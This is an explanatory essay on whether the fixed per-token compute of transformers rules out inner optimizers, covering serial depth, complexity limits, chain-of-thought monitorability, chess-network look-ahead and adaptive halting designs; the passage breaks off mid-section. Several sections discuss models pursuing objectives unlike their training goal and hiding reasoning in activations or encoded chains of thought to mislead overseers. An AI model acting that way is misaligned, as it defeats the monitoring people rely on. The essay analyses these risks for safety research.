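# Adaptive computation, looped transformers and latent reasoning: what they do to the argument that fixed compute rules out inner optimization

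## Background: how a transformer spends computation, and what an inner optimizer would be

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Almost all such models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, using the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. Some writers on AI safety find this reassuring because they think it leaves too few consecutive steps per token for a network to run a long search for ways to reach a goal of its own. Several newer designs drop the fixed stack. Some networks learn when to stop computing, some run the same layers repeatedly, and some reason in hidden numerical states that never become words. Whether the argument still holds for these designs depends on what exactly the fixed stack limits and on what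 a search inside a network would be.

### One token through the stack

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "Thanks for all the", after which a good model should give a high probability to "fish". The model first replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. In their example, "thanks" is number 5 and "the" is number 2,224. Each number selects a row of a learned table, and that row is the token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. In the original transformer of 2017, *d* was 512. The model then adds to the embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

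Follow the last token, "the", from here. Its vector enters the first layer, where attention comes first. The layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and it does the same for every earlier token. It compares the query of "the" with the key of each token up to and including "the" itself, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is a weighted sum of the values:

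output at position *i* = sum over all *j* ≤ *i* of weight(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*)

where the weights come from a softmax (a function that turns any list of scores into proportions) over query(*i*) · key(*j*) / √*d*ₖ, and *d*ₖ is the length of the key vectors. A real layer runs several of these attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices. After attention comes a small feedforward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Attention is therefore the only place where one token's processing can affect another's.

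Each part of the layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. On this view, an attention head copies information from one token's stream into another's. The stream at "the" mostly represents the word "the" in the early layers, but mostly represents the model's prediction of the next word by the late layers.

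Current models have anywhere from a dozen to a hundred or more layers. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector at "the" into one score for each vocabulary item, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One run from the input to this probability distribution is called a forward pass. A simple procedure outside the network then samples a token from the distribution, say "fish", and appends it to the text. Then the next pass begins.

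### Total operations, width and depth

"The amount of computation" in a forward pass can mean the total number of operations, the number that run at the same time (the parallel width), or the length of the longest chain in which each step has to wait for the one before (the serial depth). Two methods can use the same total number of operations but differ in width and depth. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in seven steps. Adding them in pairs also takes seven additions but only three steps, with four additions in the first step, two in the second and one in the third.

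| Adding eight numbers | Total additions | Most at once | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a chain | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| As a tree | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The tree does just as many additions, but it finishes sooner because four adders work at the same time in the first round. A tree adds *n* numbers in log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, so a million numbers take twenty steps.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the steps in neural networks this way. Its smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. All the multiplications in a layer happen in one step, adding four products takes two steps, and the whole network has a depth of nine. It performs 47 operations in total, with up to sixteen multiplications at once. In a language model the gap between work and depth is very large. The LessWrong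 post *how fast can we perform a forward pass* makes a similar point about clock time. If a machine runs a thousand passes in parallel and each takes a second, the time for a pass is still one second.

The claim that a transformer spends fixed compute on each token holds well for depth but only loosely for total work. In a longer text, attention has more keys to compare and more values to add, so a pass takes more computation. Depth barely increases, because the number of layers stays the same and doubling the length of the text adds only one step to the tree that sums over tokens in each layer.

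Depth matters because not every calculation can be rearranged into a shallow tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a series of actions when the outcomes are uncertain. An ordinary step-by-step algorithm solves this problem in reasonable time, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve it. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. This theoretical result concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't establish how much planning a particular network could do on a small problem.

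### Why information does not flow back down

After producing "fish", the model applies the attention formula again at the next position. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows that the formula uses only the current token's query, but the keys and values of every token so far. The earlier keys and values have not changed, because no token attends to anything after it. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache, which saves work without changing any result. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how the model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, filling the cache, and then processes one new token at a time, adding a key and a value at each layer.

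The key-value cache is also a restricted kind of memory. In the equations of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state at that layer, and the cache holds a separate set for each layer. Suppose that in a model with 48 layers, layer 40 computes a useful result while processing the hundredth token. At later tokens, layers 41 and above can retrieve that result through attention. Layers 1 to 40 cannot, because nothing they attend to contains it. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up one layer each time attention carries it to a later token. The longest path from the prompt to the next prediction therefore runs through 48 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

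The token sampled at the top of the stack becomes the input to layer 1 at the next position. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, identify this as the only way for a late layer's result to reach an earlier layer. It can pass on little information, since one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while the final hidden vector may hold thousands of numbers.

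Chain of thought uses this route. A model multiplying two long numbers can write down a partial product, and every later pass can read it at layer 1 and build on it with all the layers. If our 48-layer model writes a thousand tokens of working, the chain of dependent steps can run through 48,000 layers instead of 48. Korbak and colleagues describe the written text as working memory, and cite a theoretical result that a transformer with chain of thought is strictly more powerful than one without. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer.

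Written reasoning is attractive for oversight because people can read how the model reached its answer, or at least the part of the process that passes through words. Korbak and colleagues write that a long calculation has to leave something in the text, but that a model could in principle use words with meanings of its own, or write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. How much it can do there depends on the architecture. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that if written tokens count as readable and hidden states as unreadable, the longest unreadable stretch of computation in a standard transformer is proportional to the number of layers.

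### Inner optimizers

Training a network is a form of optimization. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this process the base optimizer and ask when the network it produces will also be an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A trained network that fits this definition is a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

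An inner optimizer's objective need not match the training objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its performance in training. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and some red furniture would show which.

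A network that has learned through training to predict the results of several plans and pick the plan with the best predicted result is an inner optimizer. A lookup table that stores the right output for every input is not. A thermostat is not one either, because it only compares a reading with a target temperature and switches the heating on or off, without searching through alternatives. The distinction depends on the algorithm inside, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an inner optimizer. The line is not sharp. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define", and a network that scores four candidate words in parallel and keeps the best is arguably doing a very small search. A search like that fits easily into a fixed stack of layers. The worry is about open-ended optimization, where the number of steps depends on the problem rather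 than the architecture.

Training a network only to predict text does not establish that it is doing something simpler than any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a comparison with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Training rewards next-token prediction, but the algorithm that does the predicting could be almost anything that fits.

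Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favour an inner search. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Let *N* be the number of different situations the network has to handle, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend everything on tuning responses in advance, or it can spend *f(x)* on building a network that does *x* bits of search for itself whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

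(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. Take some invented numbers: *P* is 1,000, and a network that can do 10 bits of search costs 500 to find. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, and the searching network only 60. With 100 situations tuning gives 10 bits and the searching network 15. Variety favours search, because training has to divide its effort among all the situations while the network can put its whole search into the one at hand. The model is crude, as they say themselves. But it comes with a footnote that matters a good deal here: *x* has a maximum, since a trained network has only so much computation available when it runs. The fixed-compute argument is in effect a claim about how low that maximum is.

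### Goal agnosticism, and the characters a model writes

Even a network that did search internally might not be searching for ways to change the world. In an *FAQ*, the writer porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, it cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about the outside world; any utility function it has values only the right output for a given input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction.

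The second condition is meant to exclude cases like porby's machine with a switch, which does nothing when the switch points left and pursues the worst possible outcomes when it points right. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but it is still dangerous. According to porby, a language model is more like a machine whose switch has an astronomical number of positions, very few of which are dangerous.

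Goal agnosticism is a different property from the absence of an inner optimizer. A predictor could search hard for the likeliest next word and remain goal agnostic, as long as the search aimed only at the prediction. A goal-agnostic model can also write the words of someone who has goals. Given the record of a chess game between masters, it may produce winning moves, and it makes sense to say that the player it is imitating prefers some board positions to others. The same model will produce blunders if the record shows a beginner. The preference belongs to the character, or simulacrum, and the model is the process that generates characters from context. porby does not claim that the characters are safe, since a strong predictor prompted to continue a dangerous agent's plans will produce such plans.

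All of this assumes that the designers fixed the number of layers in advance. If the number of steps per token can grow with the problem, the limit on *x* rises, and the model can finish a longer calculation before it outputs a word. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues listed recurrent networks among the designs more likely to produce inner optimizers, because such networks can store intermediate results and keep computing. porby's confidence also rests partly on how little computation current models can do between input and output. But a model that has enough computation to run a search may not run one, and a model that searches for better predictions may not have a goal about the world. The consequences of a variable number of steps depend on whether the extra computation leads models to search, and whether that search serves such a goal.

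## The fixed-compute argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from an observation in porby's notes on what a network can compute in one forward pass. A model like GPT predicts each token in constant time, so an algorithm that needs more consecutive steps than the network has cannot run in one pass. porby adds that no training data or better optimizer can change this. porby limits the claim to a single pass, setting aside anything the system carries from one pass to the next, such as sampled text or a recurrent network's memory.

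Getting from there to a conclusion about inner optimizers takes more premises. The full argument below is a reconstruction, and it is only part of porby's case for goal agnosticism. That case relies mainly on the claim that training would remove a goal-driven bias because the bias would make predictions worse. porby expects this to hold for recurrent networks too.

1. The architecture fixes the number of serial steps that the model spends on each token.
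2. Results from late layers can get back to early layers only through sampled tokens.
3. Open-ended optimization needs a number of serial steps that grows with the problem.

So open-ended optimization cannot run inside one token's computation.

4. Whatever runs across many tokens belongs to the text. People can read it, and training on prediction has shaped it.

So the predictor has no open-ended optimizer of its own.

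Without premise 2, the argument would allow a 48-layer network to run the first 48 steps of a search at one token, pass the unfinished state back to the first layer, and run the next 48 steps at the next token, while outputting only ordinary prose.

### Why a fixed stack counts as a shallow circuit

Complexity theory gives premises 1 and 3 a precise form. It models a computation as a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if there is a family of circuits for it, one for each input length *n*, that meets these conditions:

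- the depth is the same constant for every *n*;
- the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*;
- the gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each may read any number of inputs.

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer. The tree of additions in the previous section needed more rounds for longer lists because each adder took only two numbers. TC⁰ circuits don't have that limit, so they can sum over even a whole text in constant depth.

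A transformer fits this description. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2023 theorem that a TC⁰ circuit family can compute the result of a transformer's forward pass if the number of layers is fixed, the context is at most polynomially long, and the network's internal numbers have about log *n* bits of precision. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results put transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

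The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside is composing permutations of five objects. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of *n* rearranges them. One instruction swaps the first two cups. Another moves every cup one place to the right and brings the last cup round to the front. Swapping and then shifting turns ABCDE into BACDE and then EBACD. Shifting and then swapping gives EABCD and then AEBCD. Because the order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement. The order wouldn't matter if the instructions turned a dial with 60 positions by given numbers of places. The answer would then be a sum, and shallow circuits are good at computing sums.

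Tracking the cups by applying one instruction after another takes *n* steps. A tree takes fewer, because two neighbouring instructions combine into a single rearrangement, and pairing them up repeatedly reduces 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds. The problem is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

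Nobody knows how to track the cups in a constant number of rounds, and we have good reason to doubt that anyone will. David Barrington's 1989 theorem implies that tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) gives the corollary that circuits of polynomial size and constant width solve exactly the problems in that class. Such a circuit can carry only about as much information from one stage to the next as the order of five cups, but that is enough. If TC⁰ circuits could track the cups, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

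The claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is an assumption, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls widely believed but unproven. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem, with no explicit bound known beyond a small constant depth. Such statements now need a date, because *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a week in November 2026 in which AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and settled the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. None of the results it describes separates TC⁰ from NC¹, so the assumption was apparently still unproved in late November.

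### What small transformers do with the cups

He and colleagues ran the permutation problem on small transformers trained from scratch. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a blind guess is right one time in 60. They supplied the correct running result at every position during training, so the models did not have to find the method alone. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer model kept the running result right for about 8 instructions, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. The models failed past those lengths, and longer inputs did not raise the limits.

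We would expect the collapse from the theory, but the number of layers is a poor guide to how many steps of a problem a network can complete. Eight layers carried out 110 consecutive instructions, because a layer can combine several at once, and doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled how many instructions the network could carry out.

With a chain of thought that recorded the running result after each instruction, the models were right every time on inputs of up to 128 instructions, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, which is chance. Chains that recorded the result less often also left the models at chance. That looks more like a failure of training than a limit of depth, since a four-layer model that can track 30 instructions in a pass has enough layers to combine two. Training also fell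 short on a related problem that a shallow circuit can solve. Without a chain, the models reached only a quarter of the possible accuracy on it. The theory sets an upper limit on what a network can compute, but a trained network may stay well below that limit.

Their theorems, which go further than the experiments, state that no transformer, however trained, beats guessing on long inputs to this problem without the content of its chain. At the precision assumed above, this result must assume TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because a proof that shallow circuits cannot track the cups would also prove that the two classes differ.

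### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer runs another pass for each token it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that these extra passes let it simulate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token of working records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. On the next pass, attention adds up all the earlier movements to find where the head is now, then looks up the symbol last written there. Since each token simulates one step, *t* tokens are enough for any computation that takes the machine *t* steps.

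They also proved that a transformer whose chain grows only as log *n* can solve nothing outside the class L, the problems that a machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. That left open whether such short chains help at all. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a transformer with such a chain still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. With a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains of that length is only polynomial in *n*. A shallow circuit can therefore contain one branch for every possible chain, check in parallel whether the model would have written each token of it, and accept if the valid chain ends in "yes".

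| Tokens of working for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything a finite automaton can do, including tracking the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The rows from *n* upwards assume an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention covers only tokens before the current one and spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects. They also use a slightly generalised form of the normalisation step inside each layer. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

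A polynomial number of chains can also be very large. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ *n* is ten, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token chains. A circuit with a branch for each chain is mathematically valid, but no one could ever build it. In practice, ten written tokens may well let a model do something it could not do in one pass.

The row for P matters most to the fixed-compute argument, because the same predictor, with the same number of layers, can run any polynomial-time search if it is allowed to write for long enough. Premises 1 to 3 therefore show at most that open-ended optimization can't happen within a single pass. It could still happen in the text, so the argument needs premise 4 to cover that case.

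### A short search fits into a fixed stack

Premise 1 is true of ordinary transformers, but the fixed number of steps need not be small. The method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives an upper bound of several thousand elementary steps for one pass of a current open model. Chess provides the best evidence of what a network can compute with a fixed number of layers.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move in one pass. Used this way, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is also a kind of predictor, because its developers train it to match how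 often the external search visited each possible move.

The experiments used puzzles with a single winning move. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network did not, to exclude positions where simple pattern recognition is enough. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. A network that looks ahead should contain some trace of the rook's move to h4 before it selects the knight move.

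They found one by patching activations. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activation at one square from that run into the run on the real puzzle, and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the largest cut from patching any other square was only 0.55.

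One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million attention-pattern entries, and setting a single entry in this head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple read-out trained on the activations also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy, counting each player's turn separately.

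Following one forced line isn't a search, because a search has to compare alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found behavior closer to search in the same network. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and there is evidence that it considers several possible sequences. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

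Even so, the look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have played after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move appeared in the middle layers but was not the final output, even though all the traces of look-ahead were present. Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to counter the late layers' bias toward safe moves, the network played 71.7 percent of the abandoned solutions.

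None of this contradicts premises 1 to 3, since the 15 layers limit how far ahead the network can look. But it does show that a network with a fixed number of layers can still look ahead. Leela's network, a predictor, learned to look several moves ahead because that helped it predict. It is less clear whether the network is an inner optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. Their definition requires an explicitly represented objective that the system uses to select among options, and look-ahead alone does not establish one.

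### Width and memory can stand in for steps

Premise 3 is true almost by definition, because "open-ended" here means that the problem determines the number of steps. Its practical importance depends on how many useful searches have to be serial, and many do not. With enough width, a network that could score one plan in 20 layers could score a thousand plans in the same 20 layers and pick the best in a few more. Serial depth becomes necessary when the choice of what to try next depends on the result of the last attempt.

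In a parallel search, though, the number of plans to cover grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With ten options at each decision, six decisions give a million plans and twelve give a trillion. A wide network can check every plan over a short horizon, but soon has too few units as the horizon grows. In the extreme case, a network needs no search at all, because it can look up the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a lookup table can compute any function at low depth if its size may grow exponentially, so they exclude such circuits from their measure. porby has the same reservation, and warns that a network may use large tables to fit an algorithm into fewer steps.

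Real networks are somewhere between the table and the algorithm. A chess network can learn from the geometry of positions alone that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, and so skip the calculation that would justify the move. The search happened during training, and the network stores the result. A harmful policy stored this way would also need very few steps when the model runs, so the fixed-compute argument does not apply to it.

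The theory also leaves room for shortcuts, because a shallow circuit that can't solve a problem on every input may still solve it on nearly all of them. He and colleagues separate problems that are serial in the worst case from those where every shallow circuit fails on a fixed share of inputs. The cups are unusual because shallow circuits do about as badly on them as possible. Shallow circuits can do better on school and competition mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of such problems, open reasoning models still got between 13 and 33 percent right after filler replaced their chains of thought, and the largest model did best. The networks can answer those problems in one pass, and bigger networks can answer more of them.

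porby suggests finding the limit for a given task by experiment: train a network on it, shrink the network until it can no longer learn the task, and take that size as a rough estimate. The method may overestimate the size needed, since training can miss a compact solution. porby also advises against using it for anything dangerous, because it works by building the capability that it is meant to exclude.

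The argument also relies too heavily on the word "open-ended" here. Slipping a flaw into a program, or finding the phrasing that a particular reader will believe, does not require an unlimited search. Seven moves of look-ahead might be enough. Limiting the length of a search does not determine its purpose, and a model that runs a short search at each of a thousand tokens has a thousand chances to steer what it writes.

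### What gets past the token bottleneck

In ordinary transformers, premise 2 is the strongest of the four. Models can benefit from meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, without writing out their reasoning. But the filler's content does not depend on the model's results, so it cannot carry them back to the first layer. According to He and colleagues, filler adds parallel computation but no sequential depth, and it provides the benefit of a real chain of thought only on tasks that the model could do in parallel.

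The premise restricts steps much more than information. If the model formed a plan halfway up the stack, the KV cache could keep it available to the higher layers for the rest of the text, even if the model never wrote any of it down. The model could keep acting on the plan, though it could not develop it much further without writing it out.

### Whose optimizer runs through the text?

Premise 4 makes three claims about whatever runs across tokens: it belongs to the text, people can read it, and prediction has shaped it.

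The chess engine Leela is a useful test of the claim that a search written out in a chain of thought belongs to the text and not to the model. Leela can search for as long as the clock allows, and code outside its neural network runs the search loop. But the network evaluates positions and guides which moves the search examines, so it seems to contribute to the engine's aims. Similarly, a language model could record a long search in its chain of thought while a preference stored in its weights determined which branch to follow at every token. Saying that this search belongs to the text assumes that the weights contain no such preference, which is what the argument was meant to show.

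porby draws a related distinction between two places where a dangerous agent could be. If the agent is complete inside a single pass, even one output may be an attempt to deceive, and the model resembles a murderer. If the agent exists only across many passes, the model is more like the laws of physics, which can produce a murderer when they run for long enough, and the danger is that nobody notices where a series of innocent steps is heading. porby thinks it would help to confine agents to the outer loop but does not think it would be sufficient. porby also concedes that training on prediction might favour a full internal simulation of a deceptive agent if a single pass had room for one. A limit on computation would be a direct answer to that worry, but only together with strong claims about what fits within the limit, and Leela shows how hard those are to make.

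The evidence on readability is that models depend on the content of their written reasoning. In experiments by He and colleagues, replacing the chain with filler lowered open models' accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. At the end, the model apparently needs to do little more than find the sentence that states the answer.

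But a chain can be necessary for the answer and still mislead a reader. He and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not require the chain to be faithful or even legible, and they cite earlier studies in which models left out the true reasons for their answers. A chain may also omit a long calculation needed to derive one step from the previous ones, and a checker that reads the chain in a single pass cannot verify such a step.

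porby's own defence of readable reasoning is conditional. A model that cannot finish a computation internally has to write down something authentic to finish it at all, and if the model has no goals, it has no motive to disguise what it writes. A model with goals might encode its working so that the text is useful to itself and misleading to people. The readability of the text thus depends on the absence of an inner optimizer, and the argument uses readability to help establish that absence. As a proof this is circular. It can still be reasonable as a judgement about which state of affairs is likelier, provided that there is independent evidence that the model is not hiding anything.

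That evidence depends partly on training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that text is likely to be interpretable when training directly pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers. They say this argument is weaker when developers train a model to produce chains that lead to correct answers, since the chain then serves a purpose other than resembling human prose. In their view, ordinary pretraining still shaped the chain more than reasoning training did, but a large increase in reasoning training could change that. Premise 4 describes a pure predictor better than it describes the models people now use for hard problems.

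### Which premise each design attacks

The newer designs weaken the case for the premises that hold up best for ordinary transformers. A halting rule or a looped transformer lets the network run for longer before it outputs a token, so the number of steps need not be fixed. Continuous latent reasoning feeds a hidden vector back to the first layer in place of a sampled word, which avoids the token bottleneck. It also removes most of what premise 4 describes, because the intermediate steps no longer pass through words. In both cases, much depends on whether the number of steps can grow with the problem. He and colleagues note that a model with a constant number of loops or latent steps is still a shallow circuit, even though the extra steps make it deeper.

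| Design | What changes | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Halting rule | The network decides from the input when to stop computing | 1, the fixed number of steps per token |
| Looped transformer | The model applies the same layers several times before each token | 1, the fixed number of steps per token |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Hidden vectors return to the first layer in place of sampled tokens | 2, the token as the only way back |

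## Halting rules: networks that decide how long to compute

A halting rule is a test, applied inside or alongside the network, that determines when the network stops iterating and outputs a token. Whether the number of steps has an upper limit determines how much of premise 1 (the fixed number of serial steps per token) still holds under such a rule.

Suppose a network can apply a block of 12 layers between one and four times before producing each token. An easy token may pass through 12 layers and a hard one through 48, but no token can pass through more. An ordinary 48-layer stack could replace this network by always running all four passes, evaluating the halting rule along the way, and outputting the result from the pass where the rule would have stopped. Both networks give the same answers, so the theoretical limits on a fixed stack also apply to the adaptive one.

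A fixed stack of layers can't replace a network whose number of passes keeps growing as inputs get longer. Such growth doesn't require a halting rule, because designers can set the schedule in advance, for example by having the network apply its block once per input token. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) make this point about their own model in *Universal Transformers*. The model can simulate any computer only if the number of steps grows with the input, whether or not it uses adaptive halting.

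Most models that developers describe as adaptive use a variable number of serial steps, up to a cap. For these models, premise 1 has to be reworded to say that the architecture limits the number of serial steps. The reworded premise is still true, but how much it rules out depends on the cap, which ranges from 4 to 35,000 steps in the designs below.

### Adaptive Computation Time

The idea of a learned halting rule became widely known through Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a state vector from each to the next. Normally it updates the state once per input. With Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) it can update the state several times before it moves on. After update *n*, an extra halting unit reads the state *s*ₙ and computes a value between 0 and 1:

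*h*ₙ = σ(*W* · *s*ₙ + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are learned and σ squashes any number into that range. The network adds up these values and stops at the first step *N* where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves sets ε to 0.01, which makes the threshold 0.99. Without ε the network could never stop after a single step, because σ never quite reaches 1.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total goes from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1.2, so the network stops after three steps. Each step then gets a weight equal to its halting value, except the last, which gets the remainder *R* that brings the weights to exactly one. Here *R* is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The state that the network carries forward is a weighted average:

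*s* = 0.3 *s*₁ + 0.4 *s*₂ + 0.3 *s*₃

It averages its outputs with the same weights.

Left to itself, such a network tends to run for as long as it can, since more computation helps it avoid errors. Graves therefore adds a ponder cost of *N* + *R*, which is 3.3 in the example, to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + τ × (*N* + *R*)

The time penalty τ sets how much each step adds to the loss. Gradient descent can't lower *N* smoothly, because *N* is a whole number, so training lowers *R* instead by raising the early halting values. If the first two values rise to 0.5 and 0.48, they total 0.98, so the network still needs a third step and *N* + *R* is 3.02. If the second value then rises to 0.49, the network stops after two steps with a remainder of 0.5, and *N* + *R* falls to 2.5.

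Graves also imposed a hard limit of 100 steps in most of the experiments, and the trained networks stayed far below it. One task was to tell whether a vector with up to 64 non-zero entries contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT, the network was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a low enough time penalty, the average error fell below 5 percent.

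### Halting at each position, and halting at random

Dehghani and colleagues brought ACT to transformers with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and gives each position in the text its own halting values. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged so that the other positions can still attend to it. The process ends when every position has halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

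On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from several sentences of context, Dehghani and colleagues' adaptive model averaged 8.2 steps, while their best model with a fixed number used six. To find out whether the extra steps explained the adaptive model's better score, they also trained models with eight and nine fixed steps. These had perplexities of 202 and 239 (lower is better), compared with 142 for the adaptive model. The researchers suggest that halting helped by discouraging unnecessary steps on some words. On machine translation, halting made results slightly worse.

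Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the halting value a different meaning. In their network, λₙ is the probability of stopping at step *n* if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step *n* is then

*p*ₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With the values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 again, the first three steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.28 and 0.21, and the remaining 0.21 goes to later steps. When the trained network runs, it makes a random draw at each step and outputs the prediction of the step where it stops, without averaging. The training loss is

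loss = sum over *n* of *p*ₙ × errorₙ + β × KL(*p* ‖ geometric prior)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how much it counts. The geometric prior describes a network that stops with the same probability λₚ at every step, and so takes 1/λₚ steps on average. For a network that always stops at step *n*, if we ignore the cap that training imposes, the divergence is

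log(1/λₚ) + (*n* − 1) × log(1/(1 − λₚ))

PonderNet also penalizes each additional step, by about 0.105 when λₚ is 0.1, but its prior gives every number of steps some probability so that the network tries them out during training.

With that prior, which favours ten steps, the network settled at about three on the odd-or-even task. In a harder version, Banino and colleagues trained it on vectors with up to 48 relevant entries and tested it on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet took about five steps and was almost always right, while ACT did no better than chance. Training needs a cap on the number of steps, but Banino and colleagues allow for running the trained network without one. Even then, the network runs for many steps only if λ stays low.

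### Exit gates in current language models

Ouro is a family of language models that loop their layers up to four times per token. Its exit gate computes exit probabilities with PonderNet's formula, then stops at the first loop where their running total passes a threshold, rather than drawing the exit at random. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) explains that Ouro's developers replaced the geometric prior with a uniform one, which favours no particular depth, so that exits would depend on the difficulty of the input.

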